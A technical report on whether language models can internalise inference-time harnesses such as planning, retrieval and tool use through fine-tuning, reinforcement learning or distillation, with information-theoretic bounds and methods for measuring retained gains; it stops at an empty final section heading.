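# Which Inference-Time Harnesses a Language Model Can Internalise: Procedure, Computation and Outside Information

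## Harnesses, weights and what it means to internalise a procedure

A harness is the program around a language model that determines which questions reach the model, what text accompanies them, which tools the model may use and when it stops. Some harnesses do little more than pass along a user's message, while others make the model plan before it answers, search over many partial solutions, check its drafts or look things up. A harness operates while the model is answering and doesn't change the model itself, so the benefit normally disappears without it. Researchers have tried to internalise harnesses by training a model to do alone what it previously did only with the harness. Most of the direct experiments date from 2026, and their results differ on how far this works.

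### The model on its own

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay the same from one question to the next. The context is everything the model receives for the current forward pass: instructions, the question, any documents, and the tokens it has already written. The context window is the maximum length of the context, counting input and output together.

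A competition problem from *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) makes these terms concrete. Let f(x) = x + x² + x⁴ + x⁸ + x¹⁶ + …, where every exponent is a power of two. The problem is to find the coefficient of x¹⁰ in f(f(x)). Since f(f(x)) = f(x) + f(x)² + f(x)⁴ + f(x)⁸ + …, the coefficient is the number of ordered ways to write 10 as a sum of one, two, four or eight powers of two. (Sixteen or more terms would add up to more than 10.) The counts are 0, 2, 10 and 28, so the answer is 40. An easy mistake is to count 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 as the same sum, which gives 39.

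A model can answer this directly, writing "40" first, so that all the counting must happen within one or two forward passes. Or it can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that precedes the answer. Each token joins the context for the next pass, so later steps can use a partial result such as 28 once it is written. Early practitioners elicited such reasoning by placing worked examples in the context. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the result elicited rather than internalised, because the examples make step-by-step text more probable without changing the weights.

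### The program around it

A plan-then-solve harness calls the model twice on the same problem. In the first call, the program asks for an outline of a solution but not the solution itself. In the second, it provides the question and the outline and asks for the full derivation. Both calls use the same weights and differ only in context. One outline that Zhao and colleagues recorded for this problem includes the fact that (2, 8) and (8, 2) are distinct ordered pairs, which is where the slip to 39 occurs. The planner that wrote this outline had seen the reference solution, which Zhao and colleagues provide during training but withhold when they measure the harness's own performance.

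They model a harness as a deterministic program that keeps a state, and most harnesses fit a loop of this kind:

```
state = start(question)
repeat:
    prompt = build_prompt(state)
    reply  = model(prompt)           # one model call
    state  = update(state, reply)
until finished(state)
return read_out(state)
```

In plan-then-solve, the state initially contains only the question. The first update adds the outline, and the second adds the derivation. The loop stops after two calls, and the read-out step extracts the final number from the text. The only randomness comes from the model's replies, since the program's own steps are fixed.

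Commercial coding agents run a longer version of the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex, where the state is the conversation so far. The model either ends the turn with a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version to fit the context window.

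In a typical harness, prompts tell the model what to do in a given call, and control flow fixes the order of calls and the stopping rule. Checks test a reply before the program accepts it, for example by running code against test cases or asking the model to verify its own draft. Memory carries notes between calls, which a bare model cannot do because it answers one prompt and keeps nothing afterwards, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the context. Tools carry out actions the model requests in its reply, such as editing a file. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides roughly the same functions into observation, context, control, action, state and verification, and defines an agent as a model and a harness together. Anthropic's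 documentation for its coding agent makes the same distinction, describing Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

The term "harness" is not used consistently. Many authors say "scaffold" for the same thing, and "harness" can also mean the software that scores models on a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a much narrower definition. A system qualifies only if, while it runs, it has a loop of reasoning, action and observation, a tool interface to an outside environment, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. Plan-then-solve does not qualify because it is a fixed pipeline without tools. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses a much wider definition that includes any algorithm that can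 call the model. The wide sense is more useful here because much of the evidence on internalisation concerns simple pipelines that de Macedo's definition would exclude.

### Ways of changing the weights

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning on traces. A trace records the calls and replies of one harness run in order. A developer collects many traces, joins each into a single text and trains the model to predict every token from the ones before it. For the problem above, the text would contain the question, the outline, the derivation and the number 40. After training on enough of these texts, the model should respond to a bare question by writing an outline first, without a program prompting it. Sang and colleagues point out that ordinary text seldom contains such full procedures and that paying people to write them is very expensive. A harness can supply them because every run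 produces a trace.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a record for the model to copy. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward is checkable when a simple rule can determine it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used rules that checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one and whether code passed its test cases. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the chains of thought grew longer and came to include verification and alternative approaches, although the prompt had asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. The method's weakness is that each score carries little information. If an attempt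 ends in 39 because the model miscounted a pair, the reward marks the answer wrong but doesn't identify the miscount.

Distillation trains one system, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher may be a larger model, or the same model working inside a harness or with a reference solution in its context. Material that the teacher has during training and the student never receives is called privileged context. When the student copies only the teacher's text, distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning on traces. The student can also copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that these probabilities carry more information than the text because they show how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

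Training is off-policy if it uses attempts from another source, usually the teacher, and on-policy if it uses the student's own, as reinforcement learning does. Suppose the student wrongly writes that the pair (2, 8) occurs once. A teacher's correct transcript doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue from it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token the student writes, so it can correct the reasoning where it went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares these methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's moves.

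On-policy training is not always better, although the analogy makes it sound like the obvious choice. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake. In experiments reported in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), carefully tuned off-policy methods passed on the skills of several expert teachers about as well as an on-policy method.

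### Two senses of "internalise"

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the word an exact meaning. Let M be a model with its present weights, and let P be a procedure that may call M as often as it likes but cannot alter it. Write P[M] for the two working together. A model M′, of the same class as M but with different weights, internalises the procedure if two conditions hold:

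- M′(x) = P[M](x) for every input x;
- M′ takes less time on x than P[M] does, again for every x.

Training a bigger model on a small model's harness runs therefore does not count, even if it is useful in practice. The requirement to cover "every input" is also demanding, and the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained did not meet it on inputs unlike the training data. For practical use, they add a relaxed version in which the average error of M′ over some distribution of inputs need only be within a small margin ε of the harness's. Taken literally, even this version excludes a student that has clearly lower error than its harness, because the margin applies in both directions, though most experimenters would call such a student a success.

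The definition leaves open what counts as one run of the model, and the debate over internalisation often switches between two answers. In the strict sense, one run is a single forward pass, so the model writes out none of the intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues work through this case. Suppose a pass over n tokens requires r(n) computation, and the old model answers a question of n tokens by writing T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The old model uses at least r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1), while the new one uses r(n) and gives the same answer immediately. Asked for the coefficient of x¹⁰, the new model would write only "40". It need not count pairs in its layers, because the definition requires only the same outputs, which a network may reach by a different route.

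In the loose sense, one run is the model's whole reply. The model still plans, derives and checks, but in its own chain of thought, without the outside program. This is what Sang and colleagues mean by a "model-native" agent, and the self-checking in DeepSeek-AI's model is of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with the x¹⁰ problem. Without the harness, their trained model lists (2, 8) and (8, 2), considers whether they are the same, reasons that the coefficient counts ordered pairs, and reaches 40. It was right in seven of eight attempts. A comparison model, whose teacher had received the reference solution instead of a plan, failed all eight. In the attempt the paper prints, it counts the pair once and ends at 39. This is a single problem chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

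Loose internalisation does not guarantee the saving in time that the definition requires. Zhao and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens for the planner and 8,192 for the solver, and they also allow the trained model 8,192 on its own, so any saving depends on how much it writes. A plain, fixed program, called the minimal harness, must still deliver the question and, where the task needs tools, execute the calls that the model requests.

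Confusing the senses makes results look more contradictory than they are. A proof that no single forward pass can carry out a certain search is compatible with an experiment in which a model carries out that search over thousands of written tokens. Gai and colleagues mix the senses when they define success as matching the harness "from one forward pass", because the student in their competition-maths experiment reproduces an entire transcript token by token, which takes many passes.

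### Why take the harness away

The most obvious reason to internalise a harness is to reduce computation. The largest harness in that experiment makes 85 model calls for a problem that the trained student attempts in one continuous reply, though the student is less accurate. Calls that depend on one another also add delay, since a solver cannot start until the planner has finished. Zhao and colleagues also cite the engineering burden, because retrieval and control flow can fail in ways that a bare model cannot.

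Internalising a procedure can also make it usable in more products. Developers have to build a harness into each product that uses it, and Sang and colleagues describe handcrafted pipelines as rigid and brittle in situations their designers did not anticipate. A model that has learned to plan without a harness could do so in a chat window or inside another company's agent, provided that what it learned generalises beyond its training tasks.

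The scientific reason is to find out what the model itself can do. A good score for a model and harness together does not show how much the model contributed, and Zhao and colleagues observe that the combined system can improve while the model stays brittle. This also matters for safety. Someone who tests only the bare model may underrate what it could do inside a good harness. Successful internalisation gives the stronger ability to anyone who can run the model, without the safeguards that outside workflows often include. Zhao and colleagues raise this risk about their own method and recommend keeping human review for high-stakes uses. A model that has learned to check its own work still relies on its own judgement, so its checks are not independent of the model in the way that running the test cases with a separate program is.

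## Three sources of a harness's gain: procedure, computation and information

A harness that makes a model plan and one that lets it search the web may raise a test score by the same amount, but there is little reason to expect a model trained to work without the harness to keep both gains equally well. Zhao and colleagues sort harnesses by how much of the gain they expect the model to keep. They argue that once the harness is removed, the trained model has only the question and its own weights, so training can in principle reproduce all of the gain that follows from these two things and none of the rest.

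### The three regimes

A model can most readily internalise a harness that changes how it works through a question without adding anything it could not have derived. Planning, decomposition and self-checking are of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues call them "fully distillable". Their planner saw a reference solution during training, but they regard that solution as a demonstration of strategy, which the student does not need after training.

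The middle regime covers harnesses that apply a procedure to outside content. The example is a draft-and-verify harness for classification tasks such as naming the criminal charge that fits a case. The program finds five similar cases with known charges and prompts the model for a draft answer. It then fetches five cases with the drafted charge and five with other charges, and prompts the model to confirm or revise its answer. Zhao and colleagues call this regime "partially distillable" because they expect training to teach the model to compare precedents but not to supply the precedents themselves.

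The last regime, "non-distillable", covers live web search, code execution and work in a changing environment. Here the harness consults sources whose outputs are "fundamentally underivable from x or the model's weights", where x is the question. A model might still learn when to call a tool and how to word the request, but Zhao and colleagues do not test this.

Their experiments cover only the first two regimes. For planning, they write that training recovered essentially all of the harness's gain, but their results don't establish this because they measure the untrained and trained models differently. The harness raised the untrained model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 25.6% to 43.5%, counting one attempt per problem. The trained model's results are in pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. It scored 69.5% alone and 69.1% inside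 the harness, so the harness no longer improved its pass@8 score.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Probability theory makes the informational part of the argument exact. Let X be the question, W the weights, Y the correct answer and Z the outside content that a harness would supply. Without Z, the model's expected accuracy has a ceiling:

accuracy ≤ E[ max_y P(Y = y | X, W) ]

The guessing probability is the probability of the most likely answer given the question and the weights, averaged over questions. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) uses the term for the success rate of an observer who always guesses the most likely value.

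The proof holds the question and weights fixed. Everything the model writes, including its chain of thought, then depends only on the random choices it makes while sampling tokens, which carry no information about Y. The model therefore gives each answer y with some probability q(y), regardless of which answer is right, and its chance of success is the sum of q(y) · P(Y = y | X, W) over all answers. That sum is a weighted average of the probabilities P(Y = y | X, W), so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

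Suppose a server picks an access code at random from 1,000 equally likely codes after the model's training has ended, and the question asks for the code. Each code has a probability of 0.001, so no form of reasoning, including planning, self-checking and voting, can raise accuracy above 0.1%. A harness that looks up the code reaches 100%. Eight different guesses would raise pass@8 to 0.8% without giving the model any more information about the code.

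The ceiling on a model's accuracy without outside content can also be high. If a shop opens on 95% of weekdays, a model that always answers "open" is right 95% of the time, and a live lookup can add at most five percentage points. A harness therefore has less to gain from outside content when that content is more predictable.

The training loss has a related limit. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) considers a teacher with privileged context R. It proves that the student can do no better than reproduce the teacher's predictions averaged over every context compatible with what the student sees. The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | S), where A is the teacher's next token and S is the text visible to the student. This measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on the hidden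 context. In the access-code example, the teacher puts all its probability on the true code, while the student's best prediction gives each code 0.1%. If a code is a single token, the remaining loss is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and more training won't reduce it.

A gain may fail to transfer, however, even when the task requires no outside information. *PAST* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, gives an example in which the task is to write a string of T identical bits. The untrained student chooses each bit at random and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which is about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher sees the student's attempt and repeats its last bit in every position, so it always succeeds. The student has not yet written that last bit when it chooses the earlier ones. Averaged over the last bit's two possible values, the teacher's targets give 0 and 1 equal probability, so the student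 learns nothing. Yet a student that always wrote zeros would always succeed. Failed distillation is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a model lacks information.

### When computation is what the model lacks

Code execution and live web search have different ceilings, although Zhao and colleagues put them in the same regime. A deterministic program's output follows from its code and input, so if the question contains both, the right answer has probability 1 given the question, and the ceiling is 100%. A model that cannot state the output in that case lacks computation, not information. A program that reads the clock or a live database is different, because part of its input lies outside the question.

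*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but to decide when an agent may treat a tool's result as an observation. A database query returns the state of the outside world, whereas sorting or filtering only transforms observations the agent already has. Tools that get an expert opinion from another language model form a separate class, because they introduce new claims without observing anything.

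Classical information theory cannot express this difference because it assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on what the reasoner can compute. Let V be the set of available predictors, for example all networks of a certain size. A predictor's surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information that X provides about Y, called V-information, is the difference:

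I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, computation can create usable information, which is impossible under the classical definition. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the classical sense the encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same amount of information about the message's topic. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message.

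The same calculation applies to a harness that runs code. If the answer is the output of a long deterministic program, again with 1,000 equally likely results, and no predictor in V does better than chance, the question provides 10 − 10 = 0 bits of usable information. Once the harness has run the program and added the result to the context, the model has 10 − 0 = 10 bits. As with the access code, the harness raises accuracy from 0.1% to 100%. Expanding V by using a larger model or allowing a longer chain of thought might let the model trace the program and find its output, but would not help with the access code.

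Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested how well networks learn the output of deterministic programs. Among all probabilistic models that run within a time limit, their theory selects the one that minimises the model's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using that model. The model's length is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a reasoner with limited time can learn. The number of bits needed to encode the data is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that reasoner even when a simple program produced the data.

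The test used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule computes each cell of the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The models learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54 with more computation. In all three cases the starting row completely determines the answer.

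Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps amount to shifting the row by 48 places. A network can learn the shift without simulating the steps. The models found no such shortcut for Rule 30, but in another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied it only eight times, and a trained transformer learned to predict the outcome. A model might also manage the 48-step version if it wrote out the intermediate rows. That would take 48 × 64 = 3,072 cells, each of which depends on just three cells in the row before. At one token per cell, this fits within the 8,192 tokens that Zhao and colleagues allow their trained model. How much performance drops without a code interpreter therefore depends on the program, the model and the permitted length of the reply.

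Reference solutions to mathematics problems can also make missing computation look like missing information. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and let it continue from the cut. It reached the correct answer in 37% of continuations on its own and in 77% when it could see the reference solution. On attempts that had originally succeeded, it did so in 95% and 99%. Hossain and colleagues attribute the advantage of the teacher, which sees the solution, to information that the student won't have at test time. But a mathematics problem determines its answer. If each problem has exactly one reference solution, the remaining loss in their formula is zero, and a student with unlimited computing power could match the teacher. The larger Qwen3-4B gained less from seeing the solution, recovering in 50% of continuations alone and 67% with it, which fits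 this reading. The comparison is only suggestive, because each model continued its own failed attempts.

The label "fully distillable" also needs a caveat about computation. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a simple search harness can solve problems that no fixed-depth student with a short chain of thought can solve, even though the harness adds no outside information. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) covers shortages of both information and computation. In one theorem, a tool's result is an unguessable string, and in another it is a computation too long to write out.

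### Static and changing information

The ceiling on accuracy depends on W, which training changes, so training can add information that the weights lack today. Static information, such as the text of an old statute, is outside content that is fixed before training and could be trained in. Changing information, such as today's exchange rate or the result of a test the model has just run on a user's code, is created or updated afterwards.

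Storage space limits how much static information a model can hold. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) derive this limit in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* by counting a model's possible settings. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings, so it can represent at most that many different collections of facts. The number of parameters needed to store arbitrary facts therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a similar count.

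Houliston and colleagues experimented with invented biographies that give each person one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four facts takes about 31 bits. Earlier measurements that they cite put the practical capacity of language models at around 2 bits per parameter, so each person would take about 16 parameters. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 500 million such people if it stored nothing else. The small models in the experiments were less efficient and needed about 8 parameters per fact, or 33 per person. Facts that follow patterns take up less room, because a model can store the pattern once. Many specialised collections of facts would therefore probably fit in a model's weights.

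In one case labelled "partially distillable", training produced a larger gain than the harness did, and static information helps explain why. Zhao and colleagues applied their draft-and-verify harness to USPTO, a task of sorting chemical reactions into ten types. The untrained model scored 30.1% alone and 79.0% with the harness. After training on 10,000 labelled examples, it scored 90.8% without the harness, although the label implies that training would recover only part of the harness's gain. The precedents in the harness's memory were themselves labelled reactions, so the training set could teach the model the same regularities. A model trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, without a harness, reached 90.0%.

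The comparing habit did transfer. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that the harness-trained model cited a specific past case in 90% of 40 sampled replies late in training, even though its prompt contained no cases. GPT-4o was not asked to check whether the cited cases were real. The model trained by reinforcement learning cited cases in at most 5% of replies with almost the same accuracy, so the habit seems to have contributed little on this task. It may matter more for criminal charges, where the harness-trained model scored 69.5 on a measure of correct labelling, against 62.4 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

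Information that changes is harder to replace, and people often ask for it. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into "evergreen" ones, whose answers stay the same, and "mutable" ones, whose answers change. They began with real questions to an AI chat assistant, most of which were mutable, and had to add 1,449 synthetic evergreen questions to balance their data. They also found outdated answers in widely used benchmarks. One answer gives the number of teams in the Greek Super League as 18, although by 2025 it was 14. Another names Beijing as the next host of the Winter Olympics. They correct this to Milan, which also became outdated after the 2026 Games.

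A model's memorised answers go out of date gradually after training ends. Suppose that 2% of the facts in a collection change each month and that nobody can predict the new values. After a year, about 78% of the old answers still hold (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), so a model that memorised the collection perfectly would score about 78%, while an up-to-date lookup would score 100%. Retraining would close the gap, but Pletenev and colleagues note that it is too expensive to do daily or hourly. Developers can update an outside resource without changing the model, an advantage that *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also points out. No retraining schedule is fast enough for content created during the task, such as a user's reply.

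A model can learn in advance when to look something up without learning the answer. Pletenev and colleagues asked language models whether questions were evergreen, meaning that their answers do not change over time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.64, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, while a much smaller classifier trained for this task scored 0.91. This supports the suggestion that training can preserve some of the procedure around a tool even when it cannot preserve what the tool returns.

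### Predictions for each kind of gain

This report divides a harness's benefit into procedural, computational and informational gain, and splits information into static and changing. The division combines the regimes of Zhao and colleagues with the idea of usable information, but none of these works makes it.

Suppose a model scores 30% alone and 90% inside its harness. Suppose also that the best possible model of the same size and reply length, with no new facts in its weights, would score 60%, and that unlimited reasoning from the same question and weights would raise the score to 80%. The procedural gain is then 30 points, the computational gain 20 and the informational gain 10. Researchers can measure the 30% and the 90% directly, but they can usually only estimate the 60% and the 80%, because a failed training run doesn't prove that no better set of weights exists.

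A component's name is a poor guide to what it supplies. *Harness-Zero* (2026) identified 28 behaviours that a model showed inside an elaborate harness but never inside the one used for comparison. They came from tools, memory, written skills and middleware (code that runs between the model and its surroundings). After training, the model showed these behaviours in an average of 82.3% of the cases tested, and the recovered behaviours came from all four sources. This figure does not measure whether the model's answers were right. Still, the result suggests that a tool partly contributes a way of working, which training can preserve even if the tool's outputs are unavailable.

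The table therefore treats each shortage separately, although a real harness may make up for several at once. The prediction for changing information is based on a proven upper bound, so a contrary result would mean that the model already had the content.

| What the model lacks | Typical harness | Predicted fate of the gain after removal | Finding that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
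| A procedure it could carry out but does not use | Plan-then-solve; checking its own draft | Most of the gain remains | Well-tuned training repeatedly fails to recover the gain, although the model is large enough and may write enough tokens |
| Computation | Search over many attempts; running a deterministic program | The gain remains only as far as model size and reply length allow | A model of fixed size and reply length keeps matching the harness as the number of necessary steps grows, on tasks without shortcuts |
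| Static information | Retrieval from a fixed collection | The gain remains if training covers the content and the weights have room for it | Recall stays poor after thorough training on facts that fit comfortably in the weights |
| Changing information | Live search; reading a user's current files | Accuracy falls to that of the best guess or below, though the habit of looking things up may remain | Accuracy exceeds the best-guess ceiling, which would point to leaked content or a wrong estimate of its predictability |

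## Testing whether a gain survives when the harness is removed

Researchers have to measure what a harness component supplies, because its name is a poor guide. Before training, they can remove parts of the harness and see how the untrained model's score changes. After training, they can compare the trained and untrained models, each with and without the harness. The first test takes little compute and helps predict whether training is worth trying. The second measures what training achieved, but it needs a model trained on the same tasks without the harness as a control, and studies often leave this control out.

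### Removing the content before training

Zhao and colleagues recommend a quick check before training. The developer runs the harness on the untrained model, keeping the harness's steps but removing its privileged context, and measures how much of the gain over the bare model remains. If a large part remains, the gain comes mainly from how the harness orders the model's reasoning, and they expect training to preserve it. If the score collapses, they conclude that the harness relies on outside information.

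Their planning harness passes at least part of this check, because its gain of about 18 points came without the reference solution. They don't report the score with the solution, so we don't know what fraction of the full gain survives.

An invented example shows why the result needs care. Take a draft-and-verify harness, which makes the model check its answer against similar past cases. A developer tests the untrained model with each half of the harness separately:

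| | No cases supplied | Similar cases supplied |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 40% | 50% |
| Draft, compare and revise | 46% | 70% |

The full gain is 30 points, from 40% to 70%. If the developer removes the cases first, the score falls to 46%, so the cases seem to be worth 24 points and the steps 6. If the developer removes the steps first, the score falls to 50%, so the steps seem to be worth 20 points and the cases 10. Both calculations are correct. The steps and the cases have an interaction of 70 − 50 − 46 + 40 = 14 points, which appears only when both are present, so it counts towards whichever the developer removes first.

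The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Here it gives 13 points to the steps and 17 to the cases. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the shared 14 points, but it doesn't predict what training can preserve. The check by Zhao and colleagues always removes the content first, so only 6 of the 30 points would survive it. If the model's weights already stored enough similar cases, training might still teach it to recall and compare them, and so preserve far more of the gain.

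Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, measured interactions of this kind by testing all 32 combinations of five harness parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and questions that required combining facts from several documents. Over ten repeats of the main combinations, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.215, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.220 when reflection was also present. These differences are small. A formula with one fixed effect per part explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, largely because tool use mattered far more than any other part.

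Parts of a harness can also overlap, so that each seems valuable alone but adds little to the rest. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live* (2026) tested each part by adding it alone and then removing it from the full harness. The full harness's gain was far smaller than the sum of the gains from each part alone, and one of the four parts provided almost all the value.

A collapse may also happen simply because the rest of the harness needed the part that was removed. *SkillShapley* (2026), a study of which steps matter in written skills for agents, points out that removing a middle step can make a tightly linked pipeline fail altogether. In Liu's experiment, the instructions for submitting a final answer were in the tool-use part, so every combination without tools also lacked them, which partly explains why those combinations scored near zero. For the invented harness above, a developer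 could supply unrelated cases instead of none, so that the later steps still had something to work on.

Training can still succeed after a genuine collapse, because it can add static information, as the results on chemical reactions suggest. A gain that survives may not come from the procedure, since the remaining steps still give the model extra calls and tokens. The developer should therefore also let the bare model generate as many tokens as it does with the harness.

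### Comparing four scores after training

The comparison after training uses four scores. Let U be the untrained model's score without the harness and U_H its score with the harness, and let T and T_H be the same scores for the trained model. Then:

retained share = (T − U) / (U_H − U)

reattachment gain = T_H − T

If U is 40%, U_H is 70% and T is 64%, the retained share is 24/30, or 80%. If T_H is 65%, the harness adds only one point to the trained model's score, as one would expect if the model had internalised it. If T_H is 85%, the harness still adds 21 points. The model has probably learned something the harness doesn't supply, such as facts about the subject, which would make the 80% misleading.

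The retained share can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and it is unstable when the harness's original gain is small. In *Harness-Zero*, the specialised harness raised a small model's score on spreadsheet tasks from 31% to 39%. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 43%, 44% and 49% without the harness. Because the harness had added only eight points, this six-point spread gives retained shares of 150%, 163% and 225%.

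The choice of checkpoint can also inflate the measured gain. Zhao and colleagues tested their classification models every 15 steps during 300 steps of training and reported the highest score. This treats the training methods alike but favours them over the untrained model, which had no comparable chance to benefit from a lucky measurement.

The choice of minimal harness also matters because it sets the baseline. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of Qwen3-8B in four coding harnesses. The best and worst versions differed by 0.91 points when averaged over the harnesses, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 7.13 points when averaged over the versions. Reinforcement learning in those four harnesses improved on the starting checkpoint by an average of 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how the rewards were compared.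 Neither method produced a significant improvement in a fifth, minimal harness that wasn't used in training. Developers therefore need to test a skill in a minimal harness to know whether it survives there.

The results of reattaching a harness are hard to interpret. Putting the harness back on the trained model lowered accuracy on chemical reactions from 90.8% to 83.6% and the score on criminal charges from 69.5 to 68.4. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had internalised the harness, and that reattaching it then interfered with the model's performance.

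One of their examples suggests how. Two men fought with a third, who later died of a cardiac event triggered by the fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model named both negligent homicide and intentional injury, which earned partial credit. The harness then supplied five similar cases, all involving intentional injury, and five contrasting cases about other crimes, such as trespass and theft. This time the model named only intentional injury and scored zero. The same one-sided cases might have misled a model that had never trained with the harness, but Zhao and colleagues did not test their comparison models with the harness attached.

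*PATS* (2026), a paper on temporary support for agents in reinforcement learning, tracks the reattachment gain during training by attaching a fixed library of 55 entries at successive checkpoints. The library raised the success rate, relative to the score without it, by 37.8% at the start, 49.0% after 10 steps, 18.5% after 20 and 3.5% after 40. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because the same gain in points is a smaller percentage of a higher baseline. If a library always added 10 points, its relative gain would be 50% on a baseline of 20% and 12.5% on a baseline of 80%. The rest could be because the model absorbed the library's advice or because it learned the tasks through practice.

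### Training without the harness as a control

Researchers can separate these explanations by training a second model on the same tasks without the harness. In the invented example, the first model's score rose from 40% to 64% after training. If the second model reaches 61%, practice alone accounts for 21 of the 24 points gained, and the harness contributed at most 3.

The criminal-charge results show how much this control can affect the conclusion. The harness raised the untrained model's score from 55.3 to 60.2. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the harness scored 62.4, so by the formula it "retained" 145% of the harness's gain despite never having been trained with it. The harness-trained model scored 69.5, which suggests that the harness did contribute. The fair measure of that contribution is the lead over the best comparison model, which scored 64.3 after training with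 a teacher that saw the correct answers. That lead is about 5 points, compared with 14 over the untrained model.

*Harness-Zero* compares its main method with two controls. In the main method, Qwen3.5-9B proposes steps in a minimal harness, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews each one using guidance adapted from a specialised harness. The reviewer replaces poor steps before the program executes them, and Qwen then trains on the corrected records. In the first control, Qwen trains on its own successful attempts and has twice as many attempts to draw on. In the second, the reviewer has no guidance, which separates the harness's contribution from the stronger model's.

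| Success rate (%) | Spreadsheets | Tasks across several apps | Finding a chemical's ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Trained on its own successes | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Trained with an unguided reviewer | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 |
| Trained with a guided reviewer | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |

On the app tasks, both controls matched the specialised harness without any guidance from it. Of the 32 points that the main method gained there, only the last 9 to 11 can count as evidence of transfer, which is five or six of the 56 test scenarios. On the other two tasks, the controls stayed close to the untrained score or fell below it, so the evidence for transfer is much stronger.

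### A legal agent with and without its harness

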